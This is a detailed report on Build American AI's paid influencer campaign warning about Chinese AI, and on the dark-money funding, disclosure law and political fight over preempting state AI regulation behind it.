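# The China-threat message in Build American AI's influencer campaign and the fight over US AI regulation

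## The groups behind the campaign and the dispute they entered

In May 2026 the technology magazine Wired reported that Build American AI, a US nonprofit with ties to a large political fund, was paying social media influencers to praise American artificial intelligence and, later, to warn their followers about Chinese AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarizes Wired's findings, the warnings concerned American jobs, data privacy and national security.

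The fund is Leading the Future, a network that AI investors and executives set up in August 2025 to elect candidates who favor light regulation of AI and defeat those who do not. Its main legislative aim is a single federal standard to replace the AI laws that states have begun to pass. A rival network, Public First, favors stronger rules and has received money from the AI company Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the 2026 party primaries at $50.7 million.

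### Super PACs, nonprofits and dark money

US law caps what a donor may give to a candidate for Congress, but not what a super PAC may raise or spend, so long as the committee neither gives to candidates nor coordinates its spending with them. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, corporations and very rich individuals have become a major source of election spending, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). (The center campaigns for tighter rules on political money.) A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who gave, how much and when.

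A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues without publicly naming its donors. Its issue advertisements can closely resemble election advertisements. According to the news outlet NOTUS, if a nonprofit runs an advertisement that judges a named candidate's AI record but avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it owes the government only an annual tax filing with its total receipts. Political spending is usually called dark money when the public cannot identify the original donors.

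In a network with both a super PAC and a nonprofit, donors who give to the super PAC appear by name in its next filing, but they can stay anonymous by giving to the nonprofit instead. If the nonprofit then passes money to the super PAC, the filing lists the nonprofit as the donor and doesn't show who originally gave the money. The network can therefore publish a long and accurate list of contributors that still omits the donors behind a large part of its money.

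### State AI laws and preemption

When Leading the Future started, Congress had passed no general law on AI, and states were writing their own. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 date from this period. All three put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override state AI laws by legislating on the same matter, which is called preemption. Its effect depends on whether Congress replaces the state rules with a strict national standard, a lenient one or nothing at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and put almost nothing in its place. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had both been supportive of the moratorium (Quiroz-Gutierrez,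 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*), but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. A second attempt to limit state laws failed in Congress the same year.

The industry calls the problem of differing state laws a "patchwork". A company that offers one model nationwide would have to satisfy every state's law at once, and the laws may have different requirements. That burden is real and is a reason to have one national rule, but it leaves open how strict the rule should be, and most of the suspicion comes from that open question. Leading the Future says it wants a "national regulatory framework", a phrase NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

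### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

Leading the Future announced itself in late August 2025 in a statement reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The organizers wrote that they had more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed". They listed as supporters Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna; the investor Ron Conway of SV Angel; Joe Lonsdale of the venture firm 8VC, who also co-founded the data company Palantir; and Perplexity, an AI software company. They promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with the politicians who support them. The network was therefore using China as an argument more than eight months before Wired wrote about the influencers.

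Two political consultants run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Vlasto is also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which is the model for the network.

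According to Sledge, Fairshake built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted, and gave to allies or potential allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. Part of Fairshake's effect presumably comes from the threat of spending, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may drop a bill before the fund buys any advertisements.

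Leading the Future divides its spending by party through two affiliates: Think Big, which spends for and against Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Another super PAC, Building the Future, joined them late in the 2026 campaign to support candidates who favor data centers. Leading the Future raises most of the money. It gave Think Big and American Mission $5 million each in 2025, another $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million each in the second.

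### Whose money it is

Four people supplied nearly all the money that the network has disclosed. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally based on federal filings, the venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together gave $25 million on August 22, 2025, and another $25 million on February 11, 2026. The Brockmans gave $25 million on September 12, 2025. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to American Mission. Citation Needed puts the network's combined receipts at $80.8 million, but that figure seems to count a $5 million transfer from the lead committee to Think Big twice. Gifts from outside the network total about $76 million.

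The network itself has announced much higher figures. The table takes its 2025 figures from NOTUS, its figures for the first half of 2026 from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and its October figures from Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

| Date | Total announced for the whole network | Federal filings |
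|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $125 million | Lead super PAC received $50.3 million and had $39.3 million left |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | Lead super PAC received $25 million in the first quarter and had about $51 million left |
| End of June 2026 | No new total | Lead super PAC had $31.5 million left after sending $20 million to affiliates |
| October 2026 | No new total | Lead super PAC received no donations in the third quarter; the network had over $20 million left |

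Some of the gap may be unpaid pledges. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the second half never came. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for them. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) links his retreat to divisions inside OpenAI and to a public that had soured on AI and data centers. Hashim and Irwin cite an aide who says Conway also has regrets. The rest of the gap is presumably money in nonprofits and state committees, which do not report to the FEC.

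Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million in spending through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this practice violates federal disclosure rules.

Published accounts often say that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI fund Leading the Future. For Andreessen Horowitz, this is roughly accurate. Its two founders gave the money, but the firm is on the network's list of supporters, and its head of government affairs has publicly explained what the firm hopes to achieve through the network.

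Sources disagree about whether OpenAI itself is a donor. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), OpenAI denied giving to any super PAC, directing Leading the Future or having any view into its operations, and described Brockman's support as personal. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had told staff in February that OpenAI would not give to 501(c)(4) groups either, because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. Campaign Legal Center nonetheless names OpenAI among the donors who together gave over $180 million to AI super PACs and dark money groups. Citation Needed's list of individual gifts includes the Brockmans but shows no gift from the company.

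The best evidence against a clean separation comes from Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, who wrote in a text message in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, which published the messages, also reported that Lehane had advised on the network's creation. OpenAI accepts that he was consulted when the super PAC was set up but says he has no current involvement. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto make all the decisions. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's, as many people do. That would reconcile his first message with the denials, but it would not explain why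 he thought the corporate funders had a say.

Palantir's connection is weaker. Lonsdale co-founded the company, and it denied any direct support for the influencer campaign when Wired reported on it.

### Build American AI

Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) in the network, started in October 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described a plan to spend at least $10 million by the following spring on advertising for federal rather than state regulation. The group ran a $10 million campaign for preemption with Leading the Future that year and later hired the influencers.

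Very little is certain about who funds Build American AI. According to the totals in NOTUS's report, Leading the Future could not have given it $5 million by the end of 2025, although one sentence in the same report seems to say it did. The super PAC took in $50.3 million, sent $10 million to its two party affiliates and still had $39.3 million, which leaves about $1 million for everything else it did that year. In the first half of 2026, its income and its transfers to the other affiliates account for nearly all the change in its balance, so almost nothing is left that could have gone to Build American AI.

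By August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Leading the Future could have supplied less than two thirds of that sum even if it had given the nonprofit everything in its account that summer. It did not give everything, since it kept spending into the autumn. So at least a third of the money, and probably nearly all of it, came from somewhere other than the super PAC's disclosed donors. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer said that Moffatt and Vlasto "run LTF which funds my crew", which may be more accurate about who directs the group than about who funds it. The people who paid for the China posts are therefore mostly unknown, even though the super PAC discloses its donors.

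### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. It appeared some months after Leading the Future and has much the same structure. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is also a 501(c)(4). It also has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

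The best-known donor here is Anthropic, a company that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July and stated that neither gift may be used to influence any federal, state or local election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* noted that the first gift had been widely expected to pay for political advertisements. Some people at Anthropic have given to the super PACs under their own names, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have together given that committee more than $2 million.

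Most of Public First's money, like Build American AI's, comes from donors who have not been publicly named. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), dated June 30, reports the group's claim that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others, and in April Anthropic had been the only publicly named donor. Leading the Future claimed $140 million in April, roughly $64 million more than its disclosed gifts. Both totals come from the groups themselves, and outsiders cannot check them.

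Anthropic's condition covers only Anthropic's money. Public First Action can spend other donors' money on elections, and in the second quarter of 2026 it passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The public record of that contribution lists the nonprofit but not its donors.

Both networks treat China as a rival. Stewart lists keeping advanced technology away from China among Public First's aims, and in its July announcement Anthropic calls for tighter export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic also wants binding safety rules for AI developers in the US, and the networks are fighting over rules of that kind.

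## How the paid posts were commissioned, scripted and labelled

Wired learned about the China posts when SM4, the marketing agency running them, tried to hire Taylor Lorenz, who covers online creators for the magazine, for a Build American AI campaign. SM4 approached her even though, about eight months earlier, she had exposed a secret program that paid Democratic influencers. Several other creators then confirmed to her that they had received similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, quotes her article at length in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a May 4 press statement condemning the campaign.

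### From the agency's offer to the finished video

Build American AI, a nonprofit whose donors are mostly unknown, paid for the campaign and used SM4 to run it. Marketing agencies offered creators sums such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to bring up China and America and "why beating China is so important". The staffer said the aim was to shift public debate subtly, so that people would see China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans' safety and well-being.

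Build American AI gave interested creators a briefing document and sample lines. One sample begins "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". The speaker then warns that if China wins, it could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. She ends by declaring herself for Team USA, with three exclamation marks. The sample includes no evidence for either warning. It is written as if a parent had just learned this and wanted to share it, although an advocacy group drafted it and an agency was offering money for it.

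IBTimes UK adds that the suggested scripts had creators talk about AI and the need to stay ahead of China while they cooked or looked after children. The creator posted the video on her own account, among her usual posts about family life. Someone who followed her for parenting tips had no particular reason to expect a message about industrial competition with China, or to be on guard against one.

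The campaign began more gently. In early April 2026 Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, put up an Instagram video about how AI helps her stay organized. She said in the voice-over, "it's important we keep building it here in the US". At about the same time Uche Madson, a motherhood influencer in Virginia with 412,000 Instagram followers, told her audience that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and job creation. IBTimes UK describes another video in which a creator stands outdoors in front of an American flag, explains how AI helps in her daily life and says the US should keep its lead.

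The lines Wired quoted from Linke and Madson do not mention China, but both already present AI as something that should be American, so the later scripts only had to add a rival. By the time Wired published its article in early May, agencies were offering creators money to name China as that rival. The $5,000 price and the "Team USA" sample come from this later stage. Linke's and Madson's pay is not public, and neither answered Wired's questions.

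Build American AI chose influencers by their audiences' politics as well as the subjects they covered. The briefing document describes the creators the group had used so far as left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family, and says it now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who make lifestyle videos. This would have changed the campaign considerably, because a parenting influencer who mentions China in passing relies on trust she earned on other subjects. Followers of a political commentator come for political opinions and may give a paid one more weight, or perhaps more scrutiny.

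Some creators refused because, according to IBTimes UK, they were uncomfortable with the strong focus on China and with turning lifestyle content into political messaging. Their refusals are some of the better evidence that the people who received the scripts saw them as political.

The number of posts, their total cost and their reach remain unknown. Madson's follower count gives some sense of scale, but it doesn't show how many people watched her video. A hundred videos at $5,000 each would cost $500,000 before the agency's fee, about 1 percent of the cash that Build American AI reported having in August 2026. The group could easily have afforded either a small trial or a large operation, so the price per video doesn't show which one it ran.

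Its effect on opinion is just as uncertain. *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026), an opinion piece in favor of disclosure, cites research suggesting that influencers can move voters. In one study of Germany's 2021 federal election, 6 percent of voters said influencer content helped them decide. That study relied on self-reports and concerned votes rather than views on AI. It makes an effect plausible but doesn't indicate how large an effect to expect from a few sentences about China in a video about housework.

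### Consumer law and the missing sponsor

Linke and Madson both marked their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. It was an advocacy group attached to a super PAC, and its interest was in federal law. Followers could tell the videos were paid for but might well have guessed that the sponsor was a company selling an AI app.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) oversees election spending. Both have rules on paid messages, but a paid post about a policy issue that mentions no candidate and has nothing obvious for sale doesn't clearly fall under either set of rules.

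The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take for the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. This applies even if the message is scripted. An actor who reads out a line calling an exercise machine the best he has ever tried is endorsing it, because viewers will probably believe he means it. An endorser must disclose any connection to the advertiser that the audience wouldn't expect, such as payment, and the disclosure must be difficult to miss. The advertiser should instruct its endorsers to do this and check that they have. An agency can also be liable if it hires endorsers who leave the disclosure out.

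The FTC explains in its answers to common questions that the guides do not have the force of law. Practices that depart from them can still lead to a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and a defendant who loses may have to repay consumers.

Labelling a post as an ad may not be enough if the sponsor's name is missing. FTC staff addressed a similar problem in 2023, when they sent warning letters to two trade associations and 12 dietitians and other health influencers. The American Beverage Association had apparently hired some of the influencers to promote the safety of the sweetener aspartame, and the Canadian Sugar Institute had apparently hired others to promote eating foods that contain sugar. FTC staff told one recipient, who had used both "#ad" and Instagram's "Paid partnership" tag, that these might still be inadequate because the posts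 did not identify the sponsor, so viewers might not realize that the sponsor had an interest in selling aspartame. They also considered the platform's tag too easy to overlook on its own.

Linke's and Madson's posts had the same gap. If the FTC's rules apply to them, an unexplained "ad" label may have fallen short. But the aspartame letters were staff warnings with no court ruling behind them, and there are real doubts about whether the rules apply.

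The posts praising American AI are easier to classify as endorsements under the guides. The guides define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, and a creator who explains how AI keeps her organized is recommending something her followers can buy. However, in one of the guides' examples, a golfer's paid social media post counts as an endorsement if viewers can readily identify the brand of ball, and the lines quoted from Linke and Madson do not name a brand. The sweetener posts are a closer comparison because they promoted an ingredient rather than a brand, and FTC staff still objected to them.

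The China posts are much harder to fit under the FTC's endorsement guides. In an older set of answers, the FTC based the guides on the law of commercial speech, and the Supreme Court has usually described commercial speech as speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A warning that China may take American jobs doesn't propose one. Even if the FTC treated the warning as a commercial attack on Chinese competitors, a paid negative statement about a competitor is not an endorsement under the guides, which give the example of an exterminator who buys fake bad reviews of rival exterminators. Such a statement can still be deceptive under Section 5, but the FTC would have to show that without relying on the guides.

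Another obstacle is that the FTC Act reaches nonprofits only if they operate for their own profit or that of their members. Trade associations generally meet that test because they exist to help their members' businesses. It is unclear whether Build American AI does, and this would be hard to establish without knowing who funds it. SM4 and the creators are in business for themselves, so this limit would not protect them.

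### Election law and the influencer exemption

Election law requires even less. The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022) describes a disclaimer as a statement that identifies who paid for a communication and, in some cases, whether a candidate authorized it. Political committees must put disclaimers on their public communications. Others must do so when their communications expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat, according to an FEC draft of the same rule. Build American AI is a nonprofit that presents itself as an issue advertiser, and a post about beating China doesn't tell anyone how to vote, so the posts appear to fall outside the requirement.

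The paid posts would probably not have needed an FEC disclaimer even if the creators had endorsed candidates. In December 2023, the FEC extended its online advertising rules to political messages that someone pays to place or promote on another person's website or platform. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) quotes the commission's accompanying explanation that the new definitions do not apply "where an individual is paid to create or share political content". A super PAC that pays Instagram to show a video to a creator's followers must therefore include a disclaimer, but it doesn't need one if it pays the creator to post the same video to them.

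Two Democratic commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, objected. They pointed out that an influencer must already tell her audience when a toothpaste company is paying her, and argued that she should have a similar duty when she is promoting a candidate. According to Weber, the commission reasoned that paid creators are individuals expressing themselves. This has some merit, because a creator can sincerely believe what she is paid to say, but the same is true of a creator paid to promote toothpaste, who must still disclose the payment.

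The exemption dates to 2006, when the FEC decided that bloggers need not disclose payments from campaigns, partly because the campaigns would report the payments themselves. In its petition, Campaign Legal Center argues that this reasoning no longer holds because campaigns now pay agencies, which then pay the creators. The 2024 Biden and Harris campaign, for example, reported nearly $4 million in payments to a firm called Village Marketing Agency, but voters cannot tell from the filing which influencers received any of it. Build American AI, as a nonprofit running issue messages, doesn't file itemized spending reports like a campaign's, so the public cannot look up even its payments to the agency.

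Most platforms have their own rules requiring some disclosure on paid political posts, according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023), but they enforce them unevenly, and political advertising gets through even where a platform has banned it.

In practice, creators often decide for themselves whether to disclose. *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, an advice page from the influencer agency Currant Social, tells creators that the FTC's requirements cover only commerce, that the FEC has none for them, and that they may choose whether and how to disclose a paid political partnership. It adds that client organizations should never pressure them to stay silent. The advice is a fair summary of the FEC's position, but it states the FTC's with more certainty than the aspartame letters justify, at least for posts that recommend using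 AI.

Linke and Madson labelled their posts as ads, which was more than election law required but perhaps less than consumer law required. The China posts probably needed no label under election law, and the case for requiring one under consumer law is weak, so the campaign's legal duty to disclose shrank as it became more political.

### After the exposure

The Tech Oversight Project said a Republican operative answered Wired's request for comment about the campaign, even though its creators and audiences leaned left. The watchdog's director, Sacha Haworth, said running such ads without disclosing their source showed disdain for ordinary people. She also accused the industry's super PACs of falsely telling families they must choose between national security and protecting their privacy and children. The statement's headline lists OpenAI and Palantir among the funders, which is more than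 the disclosed donations establish.

Haworth's group, Tech Oversight, linked the posts to an allegation made in the previous two weeks by the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. The Midas Project had reported that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site. According to Tech Oversight, Republican lobbyists ran the site and used AI bots posing as reporters to seek damaging material about the industry's critics. An academic quoted in Wired criticized the influencer campaign more narrowly, saying that hidden advertising does harm because viewers think they are hearing an independent opinion. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, also covered the story in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

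The day after Tech Oversight's statement, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against two of the network's super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) explains that the complaint concerns the network's use of shell companies to pay its suppliers, not the influencer posts. No complaint or official inquiry about the posts had become public by December 2026.

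That may be because the FEC's rules gave critics so little to complain about. Campaign Legal Center had asked the commission in October 2025, before any of these posts appeared, to require disclaimers on paid influencer content, and Weber was still urging it to do so in July 2026. He proposed that the FEC copy the FTC's approach and count gifts and special access as well as cash. In Congress, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, drafted a bill called the PAID Act. The text released by the Office of Rep. Takano (2026) would require disclosure for paid political posts from January 1, 2027, and order the FEC to write the regulations by the same date. A disclosure law limited to messages about candidates would still not cover a post like the "Team USA" sample. Congress would have to include issue messages as well, which would affect every charity and campaign group that pays creators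 to talk about a cause.

### The sign-up ads and the list of supporters

Build American AI was using China to recruit supporters before it offered the subject to influencers. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined ads on Google's and Meta's platforms that asked people to enter their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. By the beginning of March 2026, the ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views. By then, the group was promoting a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. The heads of Leading the Future later told the news outlet Punchbowl that the number was close to 1 million.

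Google and Meta publish data on the political ads they sell, so the cost of the sign-up ads is known to within $100,000. The cost of the influencer posts is unknown because neither company publishes similar data on what agencies pay creators directly.

If the ads produced the whole list of 500,000, each name cost little more than a dollar and roughly one view in 20 led to a sign-up, a very high rate for online advertising. Some of the names may therefore have come from elsewhere, although Transformer concluded that the ads were apparently the main source. Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to FEC data cited by Transformer. That is about what the ads cost, though nothing shows that the gift paid for them.

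Some of the ads these people responded to said that "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to support President Trump's call for a national standard, so someone who wanted stricter rules for AI could have signed up in good faith. Other ads were more candid and opposed "state-by-state AI rules". The only reference to regulation that Transformer found on the group's website, outside the privacy policy, was in a template letter asking legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations. Transformer accepts that most of the supporters are probably real people, but doubts that many are committed to much beyond having entered their details. Brad Carson of the rival Public First called the list "vaporware", a term for technology products that exist only in announcements. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the ads.

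A list like this can be politically useful even if hardly anyone on it ever calls a member of Congress. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. The group graded candidates on crypto policy, set up local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Most of its members never became effective organizers, but having them let the industry talk about "the crypto voter" instead of a few executives with money at stake. Politicians found the group harder to dismiss because some of its members were their constituents. Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, often gets credit for designing the strategy.

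Build American AI kept asking people to add their names after the influencer campaign became public. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) describes ads from that summer that urged people to sign a letter to Congress demanding a "comprehensive national AI plan" with a unified approach to AI. Some ads used flag-waving imagery and the line that America "must lead the AI race". Others, aimed at different audiences, attacked Wall Street elitism or promised a more inclusive economy.

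### Other political groups that pay creators

Political campaigns had paid influencers, sometimes without disclosure, before Build American AI did. During the 2022 Senate race in Pennsylvania, John Fetterman's campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi for a video mocking his opponent, Mehmet Oz, as a newcomer from New Jersey. The video spread widely without any mention of the payment. In 2024 Priorities USA, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, reportedly spent $1 million on influencers. It expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post and planned to let the creators decide what to reveal about the money. SM4's offer of $5,000 was at the bottom of that range. Weber reports that Donald Trump's campaign spent $1.8 million on influencer marketing in 2020, and that political organizations approached more than a quarter of all US influencers during the 2024 election cycle.

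The closest Democratic-aligned parallel is Chorus, the program Lorenz exposed in August 2025. Its organizers offered influencers $8,000 a month to strengthen Democratic messaging online. Campaign Legal Center, citing Wired's report, says the contract barred participants from disclosing their relationship with Chorus or with the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal dark money group. This was worse disclosure than what is known of Build American AI's campaign, in which Linke and Madson at least told viewers they were watching an ad. But Chorus recruited people who already made political content, so their followers expected partisan opinions even if they didn't know about the payments, while Build American AI's first creators had audiences who followed them for other kinds of content.

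Right-leaning creators may have been paid too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which the Midas Project published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money through a marketing company called Urban Legend. It traced shortened links in their posts, which sent readers through a tracking address with a code for the creator and the campaign before opening the promoted article. Several technical clues connect that address to Urban Legend, which pays creators according to how many people click or sign up. The company declined to comment.

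At least two dozen of these link campaigns concerned AI, and some of them defended chip sales to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* had already raised suspicions of paid posting on that subject. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one carried an ad label and named Build American AI.

A single post is weak evidence of who paid for the others. Urban Legend has many clients with conflicting aims, and one of the most common themes in its AI campaigns was that OpenAI and Anthropic are too "woke". An affiliate of Leading the Future is unlikely to have paid for attacks on OpenAI, because OpenAI's president is among the network's largest donors. But the labelled post does suggest that Build American AI was paying to reach conservative audiences as well as the left-leaning ones in its briefing document. The post also named its sponsor, unlike Linke's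 and Madson's posts.

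## Why praise for American AI was joined to warnings about China

The "Team USA" script that Build American AI gave creators has three sentences. Only the second, which warns about personal data and jobs, gives followers a reason to care whether China or the US wins, so the message depends largely on those two claims.

### The claims in the script

China is certainly trying to compete. In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Researchers disagree about whether it is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to "US-associated actors". The script's argument depends only on the weaker claim that China is competing in AI, and the script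 includes nothing about how close the competition is.

The speaker presents China's effort as news, although some of her followers probably think China is already ahead of the US. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the US was. Another 18 percent called the two equal, and a third were unsure. Seven months earlier, in the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) that Morning Consult conducted for TechNet, an association of technology companies, 48 percent of registered voters named the US as the leader and 25 percent named China. Respondents to that poll could not choose "equal" as an answer, which may explain part of the difference.

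The claim about personal data is better supported, but it has little to do with which country wins the AI race. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in the US in early 2025, stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. A mother who types her son's medical history into a Chinese chatbot is therefore taking a real risk. But the risk comes from using the app and is the same whether China is ahead in AI or behind. Many Americans took that risk even though China had not won the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on both Apple's and Google's stores after its release.

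An American company can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the files that make up a trained model, so the company can run one on its own servers and keep the data there.

China can also collect information about Americans who don't use its AI. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, described a cache of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that listed dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. GoLaxy scraped social media and built psychological profiles from what it found. A parent's public Instagram posts about her children can be scraped in the same way, whichever country makes the best AI models.

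Rules on collecting and selling data would address these risks more directly than an American lead in AI. A 2024 federal law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, including information about anyone under 17, to companies under Chinese control. A parent alarmed by the script would have good reason to want more such laws, including some that bind American AI companies.

The script's message on jobs does not distinguish between automation and foreign competition. An employer can replace staff with an American AI model as easily as with a Chinese one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. Those trucks would put him out of work whether their software was American or Chinese.

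Which country leads matters more for competition between companies. If Chinese firms sold the best AI, American AI firms would presumably hire fewer people, and Chinese manufacturers that used it well might take business from American ones. This is the best argument for the script's claim, but it is speculative, and an American lead would not help workers whom American AI replaces. The script also draws on a fear of losing jobs to AI that is older and broader than any worry about China. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 77 percent of 1,000 registered voters were concerned about AI taking jobs, up nine points since June 2023.

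"Team USA" gives viewers a side to take rather than a claim they could test against evidence. In an "AI innovation race," the American side consists mostly of AI companies. Someone who wants the US to stay ahead and also wants OpenAI to prove that its models are safe has no obvious way to say both in those terms.

The quoted script mentions no law, bill or politician and has no call to action. Some of Build American AI's sign-up ads called for a national standard, but Transformer found that the group and its affiliates had never given concrete details of it. Even a follower who managed to find out that the group had sponsored the video could not have learned whether the law it favored would protect her children's data.

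### How the praise and the warning work together

American AI companies are poor advocates for themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A parent who tells her existing followers how AI helps her stay organized avoids this problem because she is talking about her own household and hardly mentions the industry.

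Modest praise for AI seems to work better than grand praise. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption. The survey showed voters quotations from prominent people without revealing who had said them. Marc Andreessen's statement that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilization has created, and that spreading it is a moral obligation, drew 32 percent agreement and 31 percent disagreement. A statement about faster scientific progress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew 38 percent agreement and 18 percent disagreement. For a quotation from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, about helping American companies win by removing red tape, the figures were 35 and 21 percent. A video about managing a family's schedule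 probably benefits from promising less than any of these statements.

Praise for AI may also reduce support for regulation without mentioning regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment that framed AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic about AI's environmental effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Environmental benefits differ from the family-life benefits in the campaign's cheerful early posts, but this is the nearest evidence that those posts could have had a political effect on their own.

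*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who consider AI a high risk are more likely to support regulating it, while trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support. These are correlations, but they suggest that praise for AI would weaken support for regulation mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, whether or not people liked the companies.

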